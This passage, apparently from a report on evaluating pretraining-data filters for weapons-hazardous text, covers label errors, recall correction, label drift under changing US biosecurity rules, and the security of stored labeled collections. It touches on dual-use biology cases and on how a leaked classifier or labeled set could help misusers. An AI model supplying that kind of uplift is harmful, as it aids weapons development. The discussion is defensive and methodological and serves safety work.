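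When the labels are correct, recall doesn't depend on prevalence. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, uses simulations to show that recall does depend on it when the labels contain errors, and that even small errors can cause a large bias. The same happens with the invented filter. Suppose readers recognize 80% of hazardous documents and wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes don't depend on what the filter did. In a test collection of 10,000 documents, half of them hazardous, they would mark 4,025. The filter removes about 3,600 of these, so recall appears to be 89%. If they labeled the whole corpus, they would mark about 2.03 million documents. The filter removed 48,620 of these, so recall would appear to be 2.4%.

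### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction that uses the test's known error rates. It works the same way for an expert who labels documents. Let p be the true share of kept documents that are hazardous, q the share that the expert marks, s the share of hazardous documents that the expert recognizes, and a the false-alarm rate. The marked documents consist of recognized hazards and false alarms:

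q = sp + a(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (s − a)

The correction subtracts the false alarms and then scales up the rest to account for the hazards the expert missed. It works well when the target is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents, and it flagged 26.1% of them. On a validation set, the classifier had caught 82.5% of the flawed skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the sound ones. The corrected share was 26.5%, close to the original figure because the false alarms and the missed flaws were nearly equal in number.

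The correction is much less reliable when the target is about as rare as the false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if the test had flagged none of the 32, and below zero if it had flagged two.

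Hazardous documents are thousands of times rarer than that. Suppose the developer somehow knows that the expert's false-alarm rate is exactly 0.5%. The standard error of the estimated share is then

√(q(1 − q) / n) / (s − a)

With 10,000 readings and s = 0.8, the standard error is about 0.09%, or 350,000 of the kept documents. The real number of misses is 4,000. A 95% confidence interval would run from no misses to about 690,000, so recall could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Reducing the standard error to 1,000 documents would take about 1.2 billion expert readings, three times the number of documents the filter kept.

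In practice, the developer also has to estimate the false-alarm rate. If that estimate comes from 1,000 harmless documents, the standard error of the estimated number of misses rises to about 1.2 million. Even estimating the rate as 0.501% instead of 0.500% changes the estimated number of misses by about 5,000, which is more than the actual number.

The correction can also produce a negative number of misses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a language model that judges whether pairs of review comments are similar, and sets negative estimates to zero. If the developer of a weapons filter did this, about half of samples of 10,000 documents would give an estimated recall of 100%. The usual confidence interval doesn't help much. It relies on a normal approximation, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation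 under misclassification* notes that the interval is known to perform poorly.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* acknowledges that the correction also assumes the same error rates across all the material. Experts' error rates surely vary between kinds of document. A reader may never mark a recipe as hazardous but often wrongly mark a safety data sheet. If the validation set contains many safety data sheets, the false alarm rate measured on it will be much higher than the reader's rate on ordinary web pages.

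### Rereading the marked documents

It is better to remove the false alarms than to estimate their number. In the sample of 10,000, the reader marked only about 50 documents. If three experts each spend 20 minutes on every marked document, the rereading takes 50 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the original reading. The panel has time to look up facts, and it can settle split votes with the adjudication rules the developer has already chosen.

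If the panel clears all 50, the sample contains no hazardous documents, and the rule of three applies as before. The upper limit is 118,800 misses and the lower limit on recall is 23%, provided that the first reader overlooked nothing. If the reader recognizes only 80% of hazardous documents, the upper limit rises to about 148,500 misses and the lower limit on recall falls to about 20%. Rereading removes most of the error caused by false alarms, but the uncertainty from the small sample remains.

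Panels make mistakes too. If the panel upholds one false alarm in 100, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 in 20,000, which adds about 19,800 imaginary misses on average. Recall would then appear to be about 60%, much closer to the true 90% than the uncorrected 1.8%. Panel members may also tend to agree with the first reader if they know that every document they see has already been marked. To reduce this bias, the coordinator can mix in some unmarked documents and leave out the earlier labels.

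The panel should also reread the documents marked hazardous in the removed sample, which adds only 28 documents. If it checks only the kept sample, the estimate will still count false alarms among the removed documents as successful removals. The developer would then credit the filter with removing 56,000 hazardous documents instead of 36,000, and recall would be overstated at 93% even if the count of misses were perfect.

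Rereading the documents marked hazardous can't find the hazardous ones that the first reader missed. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' published error rate leaves out abstracts that both reviewers wrongly rejected, because nobody looked at those again.

### Misses that experts share with the filter

Overlooked documents don't necessarily distort recall. Suppose there are 100 hazardous documents, of which the filter removes 85, and experts recognize 80 of the 100. The measured recall depends on which 80 they recognize:

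| | Filter removed | Filter kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazardous documents | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| Documents that experts recognize, if their misses are independent of the filter's | 68 | 12 | 85% |
| Documents that experts recognize, if they tend to overlook what the filter overlooks | 76 | 4 | 95% |

If the misses are independent, the experts recognize 80% of both the removed and the kept documents. The recall estimate is noisier because it is based on fewer documents, but it is right on average. In the last row, the experts recognize 76 of the 85 removed documents (89%) but only 4 of the 15 kept ones (27%). The kept documents might be oddly worded, for example, so that both the filter and the experts miss what they are about.

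The size of the distortion is easiest to see in the odds, which here means the number of hazardous documents removed for each one kept. If s₁ is the share of removed hazardous documents that experts recognize and s₀ is the share of kept ones, then

measured odds = true odds × s₁ / s₀

If a filter's true recall is 85%, the odds that it removed a given hazardous document are 85/15, or 5.7. Suppose experts recognize 89% of the hazardous documents it removed (s₁) but only 27% of those it kept (s₀). This difference multiplies the odds by 3.4, to about 19 to 1, so the measured recall is 95%. If experts instead read the kept documents more carefully than the removed ones, s₀ may be larger than s₁, and the measured recall will be too low.

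Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an old one. For typhoid, the usual reference is a blood culture, which almost never gives a false alarm but detects only about half of infections. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang et al., 2015) gives the example of a hypothetical new test that detects 80% of infections. Measured against blood culture, the test appears to detect 80% if its misses are independent of the culture's, and 96% if they are correlated. Storey and colleagues think complete independence is unlikely, because the tests look for related signs of the same infection.

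Standard statistical corrections don't solve this. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* discusses three methods that adjust a test's measured accuracy using the known error rates of the reference. All three assume that the test's errors are independent of the reference's errors, both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. In the example where experts recognize 80 of the 100 documents, such a method would leave the 95% unchanged, because it assumes the experts' misses are independent of the filter's, and independent misses wouldn't have affected that figure.

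To correct the figure, the developer needs s₁ and s₀ separately. The developer can estimate them by slipping documents known to be hazardous into the experts' reading, including some that the filter removes and some that it keeps. If the experts recognize 89% of the removed ones and 27% of the kept ones, the developer can divide the 76 by 0.89 and the 4 by 0.27 to recover the 85 and 15. But the developer can't plant a kind of hazard that nobody has recognized, so this method reveals carelessness much more reliably than a blind spot that the whole profession shares.

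### Where shared blind spots come from

Experts and filters often overlook the same documents because the filter learned from the experts. Suppose a small group of veterinary scientists labels documents about dunmoor fever, an invented cattle disease. They know the disease from journals and don't know that farmers call it "the gray wobbles", so they mark farmers' hazardous forum posts about the gray wobbles as harmless. A classifier trained on their labels learns to do the same. If these scientists also label the test set, such posts count as harmless documents that the filter correctly kept, and its measured recall is higher than its true recall.

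Using one language model to label both the training and test documents has a similar effect. So does reusing a collection of papers, as O'Brien's team did when it tested a blocklist made from WMDP papers on other WMDP papers. Keeping the test documents out of the training set doesn't help in any of these cases, because the labels still come from the same source.

A review of dental AI, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, distinguishes the accuracy of a reference from its independence. The systems look for inflammation around tooth roots in X-rays. If a dentist labels the same X-ray that the system analyzes, neither can detect inflammation that the image doesn't show. A three-dimensional scan is an independent but imperfect reference, detecting only 89% to 91% of the cases confirmed in tissue. The review accepts labels from the same X-ray if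 researchers claim only that the system agrees with dentists about what is visible.

The expert who labels a document and the classifier that scores it both rely on the same words, so their judgments aren't fully independent. More independent evidence could come from outside the text, such as knowledge of who posted it, or from a specialist who works with the people who write such posts. Developers can't confirm a label directly, because they would have to test whether the document really helps someone build a weapon. They can at least have different experts, from different professions, label the training and test sets, and take the test documents from sources that the training set didn't use.

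Shared errors can also bias a comparison between two filters. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually caused little bias in the estimated difference between two tests' detection rates. Strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not. A blocklist made from WMDP papers would have this kind of advantage over a classifier built from other material if both were tested on WMDP papers.

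A recent dispute about legal document review shows how much the choice of labeler can matter. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzes a law firm's study in which a generative AI tool appeared to find 88% of the relevant documents and an older machine-learning process only 64%. The firm treated one specialist's labels on 1,000 random documents as correct. However, the older process counted a document only if junior lawyers had also accepted it, and they had rejected 34% of the documents that the specialist considered relevant. Even with perfect software, its recall could therefore hardly have been higher than 64%. When Cormack and Grossman also required the junior lawyers' acceptance for the AI tool's documents, the tool's recall fell to 59.5%.

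The specialist may also have been wrong. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both labelers accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. The overlap between the specialist and the junior lawyers was 0.32. In an older study, one expert judged the same documents twice, and the two sets of labels had an overlap of only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the category. Cormack and Grossman conclude that independent labels can be used to compare methods that perform the same task but don't establish "an infallible ground truth".

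### What label errors do to the trained model

Errors in the labels used to train a filter also affect what a model learns from the filtered data. Rathi and Radford studied this effect using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous material. Their definition of medicine, based mostly on the topics of three sets of medical exam questions, covers symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, but leaves out public health, psychiatry and pregnancy.

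Rathi and Radford's main method removes single tokens, so they needed a label for each one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a particular theme. One language model described each feature, and another classified each description as medical or not. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 left.

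One study labeled a token medical if it activated at least two medical features very strongly. It then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one medical feature at any strength, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". It chose the cutoffs mostly by inspecting the results. It then used 8.2 million labeled tokens to train a classifier that needs less compute. The classifier's F1 on the test set was 0.894, but the same procedure had labeled the test tokens, so the score measures how well the classifier reproduces the procedure's labels.

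#### Adding random errors

To imitate worse labels, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of the classifier's decisions on the pretraining data, in both directions. The classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of tokens. Flipping 10% of its decisions would make 8.9% of all labels newly wrong and correct another 1.1%, raising the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The first few added errors did the most damage, and further errors mattered less.

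If 10% of the classifier's decisions are flipped at random, about a tenth of the medical tokens it had caught return to the training data, spread evenly across subjects. If the same number of missed tokens were concentrated in one subject, every document on that subject could stay in the data, and a model might learn the subject thoroughly. The experiment didn't test concentrated errors, which are probably more common than random ones when experts label documents.

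#### Lowering the threshold

Rathi and Radford also varied the classifier's threshold, which changed the share of tokens they removed. They explain that a low threshold can make up for poor labels because it removes nearly all of the medical text. It also removes much of the harmless text, but a sufficiently large model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In their experiments, more aggressive filtering brought models closer to the ideal of knowing little medicine and much of everything else, but only as the models grew.

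Filtering can remove a lot of harmless text. One set of runs removed up to 50% of all tokens. If a fifth of the tokens were medical, removing half of the total would remove at least three of every eight harmless tokens. Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. The study's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the text in those documents was medical according to the study's own token labels.

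Their evidence that a low threshold makes up for a poor classifier is indirect, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier. In another experiment, they set classifiers of different quality to remove 20% of tokens each, and the better ones filtered more effectively. A developer with poor labels would therefore have to discard more harmless text to get the same effect. The total loss might be smaller for weapons than for medicine, because hazardous documents are so rare. Even if the invented filter removed five times as many documents, it would keep 95% of the corpus, though many of the lost documents would be about biology and chemistry.

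#### What this implies for measuring recall

A lower threshold can make up for mistakes in the training labels, but not for mistakes in the test labels. In the earlier example of 100 hazardous documents, where the experts share the filter's blind spot, a lower threshold might catch three of the four missed documents that the experts recognize as hazardous and one of the 11 that they don't. Measured recall would rise from 95% to 99%, while true recall would rise from 85% to only 89%. The developer would probably stop lowering the threshold there, since the test set would show only one remaining miss.

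Rathi and Radford could also check their filter by openly testing the trained models on medicine. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, which is good evidence that the labels captured what those exams cover. But the exams had also shaped the definition of medicine, so the scores couldn't reveal medical knowledge that the definition left out. O'Brien's team had the same problem with WMDP.

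A classifier can also become more accurate than the labels it learned from. When Rathi and Radford trained a strong classifier on a weak one's labels, this happened with single tokens but not with whole documents. Cormack and Grossman found some evidence of it with documents. A classifier trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels had an overlap of 0.36 with the specialist, slightly more than the lawyers' own 0.32, although the difference is based on only 73 relevant documents. If the test set's labels came from the same source as the training labels, such improvements would count as errors.

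## Label drift over time

Even a test set with perfectly accurate labels goes out of date. Suppose a developer scores a filter in 2025 and again in 2027 without changing its keywords, classifier or threshold. The measured recall can still change because scientists have found a harmful use for a method once considered harmless, governments have revised their rules, experts' standards have changed, or the corpus contains new kinds of text. New science, rules and standards change which documents experts would label hazardous, which is label drift. A new corpus doesn't change the old labels, but it makes the old test documents less representative of the text that the filter screens.

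### The same filter with new labels

A test set from 2025 has 1,000 hazardous documents, and a filter removes 920 of them. The developer then revises the codebook, and experts reread the whole set. Of those 920 documents, 50 no longer count as hazardous. Another 150 documents that were labeled harmless now count as hazardous, and the filter removes 60 of them.

| | 2025 codebook | Change | Revised codebook |
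|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 1,000 | − 50 + 150 | 1,100 |
| Of these, removed | 920 | − 50 + 60 | 930 |
| Recall | 92% | | 84.5% |

The filter catches only 40% of the newly hazardous documents because the developer built it to find documents that were hazardous under the old codebook. If the experts had reread only the original 1,000 hazardous documents to save time, they would have found that the filter removed 870 of the 950 still labeled hazardous, or 91.6%, and they would have missed almost the whole drop in recall. Measuring precision would not reveal the drop either. If the filter also removed 100 documents labeled harmless in 2025, its precision on this set rises from 90.2% to 91.2% under the new labels.

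### When new science changes a label

According to the abstract about dunmoor fever, the invented cattle disease, the microbe survives for ten days in refrigerated blood. An expert in 2025 could reasonably label the abstract harmless. If other scientists later discover an easy way to infect cattle with stored blood, the survival time would help the farmhand who wants to harm a neighbor's herd, and an expert should then label the same abstract hazardous. A language model that labels documents won't change its label unless someone tells it about the discovery or lets it search, because otherwise it has only the information in its training data.

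In Australia, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues modified the mousepox virus while looking for a way to control mouse populations, and the modified virus killed even vaccinated mice. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, people worried that a similar change might let smallpox, a related virus, escape its vaccine. Two committees had reviewed the experiment beforehand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that the researchers had raised the possibility of a virus lethal to the mice but thought it unlikely, and that Jackson recalls neither committee asking for anything beyond routine containment. The plan looked harmless on the evidence the committees had, but the results published in 2001 looked hazardous.

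According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014), the researchers behind the 2001 paper argued that earlier work by others and their own follow-up work also indicated how to make viruses more lethal, yet drew little attention. A developer who collects well-known cases would include the 2001 paper and probably leave out the similar papers or label them harmless.

A document can also become less hazardous over time. In 2013, the discoverers of a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence until someone developed an antitoxin. A document containing such a sequence might deserve a lower hazard level once a treatment exists.

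Sometimes nobody can tell whether a label changed because the facts changed or because the judges did. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended removing details from two papers on the spread of modified bird flu between ferrets. In March 2012 it voted in favor of publishing revised versions of both, one by 12 votes to 6. The board cited new information that made the work look less immediately useful for harm and more useful for public health. In a leaked letter, one member complained of "a bias toward finding a solution" to an awkward situation. New facts, revised text and pressure on the members could each explain the reversal.

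### Why reviewers flagged so little

Past decisions by journals and funders reflect a standard under which almost nothing was hazardous, which limits their use as labels. Rappert gathered counts of how rarely they flagged work. Journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large research funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014. Flags stayed rare even as the US added billions of dollars to biodefense research, the kind of work most likely to raise concern.

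Rappert gives several reasons. Reviewers judged one manuscript or proposal at a time, and it is hard to single one out as dangerous when most papers add only a little to what scientists already know. Few scientists knew how others might misuse their work. Reviewers also assumed that research had benefits but expected someone to demonstrate the risks. The formal reviews missed concerns that scientists had, since nearly one in six respondents to the National Academies' survey had changed their research in some way out of worry about bioterrorism.

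In the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4.1 flagged the equivalent of about 1% of all papers, if the abstracts it scored were typical of those that matched the keyword search. That is roughly 30 to 55 times the journals' rates. Most of this gap probably comes from different criteria and different judges, so a developer who combined old editorial decisions with new labels would be using two definitions of "hazardous".

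### When the rules change

Many codebooks will borrow from official definitions, and the US definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) has changed repeatedly. The advisory board's 2007 version covered research that someone could "directly" misapply to pose a threat. The 2024 version covers research that someone could misuse with "no, or only minor, modification", but it requires the threat to be "significant". An annotator might label a document that needs one small adaptation harmless under the 2007 wording and hazardous under the 2024 wording. A document that allows direct but minor harm might go from hazardous to harmless.

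| Year | US rule | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First federal DURC policy | Federal agencies review the research they fund on 15 listed agents and toxins |
| 2014 | Policy for research institutions | Universities and other institutions apply the lists to their own projects |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Adds a separate review for research on pathogens that might cause a pandemic |
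| 2024 | Combined policy | Merges the earlier rules into two categories and covers many more agents |
| 2025 | Executive order 14292 | Suspends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |
| 2026 | New policy | Drops the agent lists and replaces the 2024 policy |

In 2017, between these revisions, the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* found no consensus, in the US or abroad, on how to manage such research.

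Research on labeling also lags behind policy changes. Greene and colleagues collected their ratings of student projects in 2021, using questions based on the 2014 guide. The 2024 policy had replaced that guide by the time they published in August 2025. They argue that their results still apply because the two documents share much of their text.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes its approach as a shift from lists to risk. It defines a biological agent as almost any microbe, or part of one, that can harm a living organism or damage supplies or natural resources. Research is "dangerous gain-of-function" if it has one of seven outcomes, or a substantial risk of one, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) points out that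 most of the seven outcomes date back to a 2004 National Academies report. The outcomes have therefore changed little in two decades, and a codebook that follows US rules will drift mainly because of changes in which agents are covered.

One example is the fungus that a student team made better at killing cockroaches. Under the 2014 and 2024 policies, a reader could rule out mandatory review by finding that the fungus wasn't on a list. Under the 2026 definition, the fungus is a biological agent, and the reader must judge whether the consequences could be significant for society. A footnote also extends the definition to the creation of mirror organisms, which no list of known pathogens could contain.

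Parts of the new policy don't belong in a codebook. The policy prohibits or restricts federal funding for some research based on the country or institution involved, and annotators who followed that rule could label two identical papers differently because their authors worked in different places.

The rules are still changing. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November 2026 as the policy's implementation date in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The report also quotes the microbiologists' society ASM, which objects that the policy defines its categories broadly. A US standard for screening orders of synthetic DNA also changes on October 13, 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that companies must then catch sequences that are dangerous because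 of what they do, even if they don't resemble an entry on a government list, and that the promised guidance had not appeared by early October.

### Experts who relabel the same text

Researchers usually measure an annotator's consistency by test and retest, giving them the same items again after some time and comparing the two sets of labels. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) explains that Krippendorff calls this consistency "stability", and that low stability reduces both agreement between annotators and accuracy against a standard.

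Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people label dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labeled 30 texts, spent two weeks labeling about 175 others, and then labeled the first 30 again from scratch. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the original assignments of each technique remained. For flattery, which is easy to point to in a text, 74.5% remained, compared with 40.8% for the vaguer "liking". Psychologists and communication experts were more consistent with their own earlier labels than the other participants were (an average alpha of 0.51 versus 0.39), but even their consistency was low.

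A developer who tracked only how often experts chose "hazardous" would miss changes like these. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since language models given the later labels as examples or training data did slightly better on the rest of the texts. The annotators also attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, so practice alone may not explain the changes.

How much annotators' labels drift depends heavily on the task. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated pairs of responses again after a substantial delay, their scores moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. By contrast, *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much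 the same places but labeled the functions differently. If experts on hazardous text behave the same way, they will mark the same passages in 2025 and 2027 but give them different hazard levels, though one expert's work on three myths is weak evidence that they do.

Annotators may also agree less when they label the same item at different times. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labeled within the same minute and 33 points lower for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. However, a kappa of 0.98 is so high that the annotators may have been working side by side. The later batches, which had the longest gaps, also coincided with academic pressure on the annotators, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of time.

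Replacing an annotator can shift the labeling standard abruptly. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a newcomer joined two experienced annotators and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatizing, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.62 in the previous round to 0.22. If the same happened on a panel labeling hazardous documents, a filter's measured recall could change because one panel member was replaced.

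News can shift all the experts' standards at once. The mousepox paper drew heavy press coverage in January 2001, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that coverage picked up again after the anthrax letter attacks that October. The letters had nothing to do with mousepox, and the paper had not changed. Experts who label documents just after an attack may similarly apply a stricter standard than they did a month earlier.

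### New text in the corpus

The evidence on label drift in weapons filters is indirect. Chen and colleagues had trouble with synthetic test documents, and Hasan's guarantee is weaker for unfamiliar toxins. Both findings suggest that a score measured on one kind of material may not apply to another.

Suppose the next version of the invented corpus keeps its 40,000 hazardous documents, of which the filter removes 36,000, and adds 10,000 more that language models have written in everyday language. If the filter removes 6,000 of the new documents, its recall is 42,000 / 50,000 = 84%. The labels in the old test set would all still be correct, but it would overestimate recall at 90%.

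Reading machine-written text may also change how people label it. Markiewicz and colleagues used only machine-generated dialogues, which experts had edited, and all five annotators the researchers interviewed said they had become more critical of such text. A panel that learns to distrust machine-written text could start to dismiss a machine-written procedure as nonsense even when its steps would work.

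### Finding the cause of a change

To learn why recall moved, a developer can change one thing at a time. Continuing the worked example, with invented figures for the second and fourth rows:

| What the developer scores in 2027 | Recall | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 documents with their 2025 labels | 920 / 1,000 = 92.0% | – |
| The same documents, reread under the 2025 codebook | 915 / 1,005 = 91.0% | Annotators and new science |
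| The same documents under the revised codebook | 930 / 1,100 = 84.5% | Rules |
| A fresh sample from the 2027 corpus, revised codebook | 800 / 1,000 = 80.0% | Corpus |

Rereading the whole test set under an obsolete codebook is expensive, so the developer can instead have experts relabel a fixed set of perhaps 200 anchor documents at intervals. The coordinator mixes the anchors into ordinary batches, and the experts don't see the earlier labels or know which documents are anchors. If three experts each spend six minutes per document, a round takes 60 hours of expert time in total. Most anchors should be borderline, because labels for obvious cases rarely change. They should also cover settled subjects, so that a changed label probably reflects a change in the annotators' judgment rather than a new discovery.

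The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If 12 anchors move from harmless to hazardous and 12 move the other way, the experts are inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 18 move toward hazardous and six move the other way, the experts have probably become stricter, because a split that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. New annotators can label the anchors before they join, which would have revealed the newcomer's standard in the stigma study. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores annotators partly on agreement with their own earlier labels.

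### Keeping the labels current

The developer should date every label and every version of the codebook, and keep old labels when adding new ones. In August, NIH (2026), the main US funder of medical research, published a draft biosafety policy with a table that lists current and proposed requirements side by side for each area of significant change. A codebook's change log could use the same format, with an added column for the documents that each change might affect.

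Recording the experts' answer to each question separately can save much of the rereading. For instance, when a government drops its list of agents, the developer can recompute the labels from the answers about outcomes, usable detail and uplift. This works only if the experts answered every question. If the old instructions let them stop once they found that the agent wasn't on the list, the remaining answers are blank for exactly the documents that the new rule adds. The old answers also don't cover questions that nobody asked, so after the footnote on mirror organisms, a developer would have to search the test set for documents on the subject and have experts read them.

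Each new corpus needs a fresh sample of both kept and removed documents. Experts can label it under the current codebook only, but the developer should also run the previous filter on it. Otherwise, a new filter with 88% recall under the revised codebook looks worse than the old filter, which had 92% recall under the earlier codebook but has only 84.5% under the revised one.

Relabeling should not depend on a fixed schedule alone. The US policy calls for a review at least every four years, yet the 2024 version lasted only two. Besides a yearly check of the anchors, sensible triggers for relabeling include a revised law or list, a published result that makes an older method more useful, a new data source, a one-sided shift in the anchors, and the departure of several experts. If press coverage prompts relabeling, the panel should also look for similar papers that received none.

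### What a recall figure should state

A recall figure should be reported with the date of the labels, the codebook version and the corpus. For example, instead of "The filter has a recall of 92%", a developer could write "The filter removed 84.5% of the 1,100 documents that experts labeled hazardous in March 2027, under version 2 of the codebook, in a test set drawn from the 2025 corpus". Readers can then see that the labels are newer than the documents and that the figure may not hold for the 2027 corpus. The developer should also publish the 92% with its own date and codebook version, so that readers don't mistake a change in the labels for a decline in the filter's performance.

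Relabeling corrects the figure but does not change a model that a developer has already trained. The filter removed documents according to the 2025 labels, and the model learned from the rest. In the worked example, the filter missed 170 documents that are hazardous under the revised codebook. The developer knew about 80 of them in 2025 and had counted the other 90 as harmless. The filter also removed 50 documents that now count as harmless, so the model never learned from them.

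A developer that hosts its own model can add refusals or screen answers on the newly hazardous subjects, and can filter the data again before training a successor. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't add safeguards to their copies, but it can keep the filter and a record of the original corpus, rescore them whenever the codebook changes, and publish the new recall beside the old one, so that users learn which subjects the training data probably included.

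## Storing and sharing a collection of dangerous documents

To relabel an old test set, a developer has to keep the documents, the labels and the filter for years, during which someone could steal or leak them. Most of the documents are already on the public web, so it's unclear how much a thief would gain.

### What a labeled set adds to public text

In the invented corpus, one document in 10,000 is hazardous. A malicious reader who picked documents at random and spent six minutes on each would need about 1,000 hours to reach a hazardous one. The same reader would need about 11 hours with the documents that the filter removed, 0.9% of which are hazardous, and six minutes with the labeled test set. Real searchers use search engines and do much better than chance, but they still have to judge what they find, and someone without training may not notice that a procedure is garbled. Someone who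 steals the test set also gets the experts' judgment, including which 20 of the 500 hazardous documents are the worst if the experts used severity levels.

Some by-products of labeling are nearly as useful to a thief as the documents. A thief with a list of web addresses can retrieve the text for as long as the pages exist. The experts' written reasons can be more dangerous than the text they describe. An expert who labels the dunmoor fever abstract hazardous might write, "The survival time matters because stored blood can infect cattle", which connects two facts that the abstract leaves separate. A field listing the steps missing from a document helps experts decide doubtful labels, but it also shows a reader what is left to find out. Each prompt in BioTIER, the refusal test by Marshall and colleagues, comes with an estimate of the skill of the person who would ask it. The same field on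 documents would let a thief sort them by difficulty.

Anyone who has the classifier can use it to rank the documents in any collection by hazard, so a stolen filter exposes more than the documents in the test set. The end-to-end filtering run by O'Brien and colleagues took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is less than $9,000 to search hundreds of millions of documents. The team withheld the text that its filter had removed but published its filtering code. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that controlling who can use such a tool also makes it possible to oversee how people use it. NTI was writing about tools that help design vaccines, but the argument applies equally well to a hazard classifier.

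A leaked collection could also undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and they suspect that an attacker's main obstacle would be obtaining good text. At 2,000 tokens each, 500 test documents contain only a million tokens. The 4 million documents that the invented filter removed contain about 8 billion, so they are the greater danger if an attacker wants to retrain a model. But an attacker may not need to, because O'Brien's filtered models could still use proxy knowledge supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. A few well-chosen documents would be enough for that.

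### Whether the added risk is large

The case against worrying is that anyone able to use these documents could find them anyway. According to Atanda and colleagues, al-Qaeda's anthrax program had only published books and articles to guide it. It got as far as a rudimentary laboratory but never led to an attack, which suggests that access to written information was not its main difficulty. In a randomized trial described by Marshall and colleagues, help from a language model made no statistically significant difference overall to how novices performed on laboratory protocols relevant to virology. If people fail at laboratory work however good their information is, a collection of dangerous documents would help them little.

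The trial is limited evidence because so few participants in either group completed the whole workflow that a real difference would have been hard to detect. There were also signs of improvement on individual steps, and the participants used models from mid-2025. Al-Qaeda's program is only one case, and nobody knows whether better-chosen articles would have helped.

The disagreement about the risk of sharing a test set is mostly about how much of a misuser's total effort goes into finding and judging text. Suppose a misuser's project would take 2,000 hours. If searching and judging take 100 of those hours, a perfect test set saves at most 5% of the time, but if they take 1,000, it could save half. The savings surely vary by subject, because a curated set adds almost nothing where one standard handbook covers everything and a lot where the useful facts are scattered over obscure pages.

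Researchers could measure this with a harmless craft, such as making an obscure cheese. They would give one group the open web and the other a ranked set of documents from it, compare how long each group took to write a correct procedure, and then have both groups make the cheese. If the second group wrote a correct procedure faster but made no better cheese, that would support the skeptics.

Until someone runs such a study, it makes sense for developers to guard the worst documents, the written reasons and the classifier closely, because a leak can't be reversed. The rest needs less protection, especially the harmless documents, which make up most of it.

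### Safeguards and their cost to the measurement

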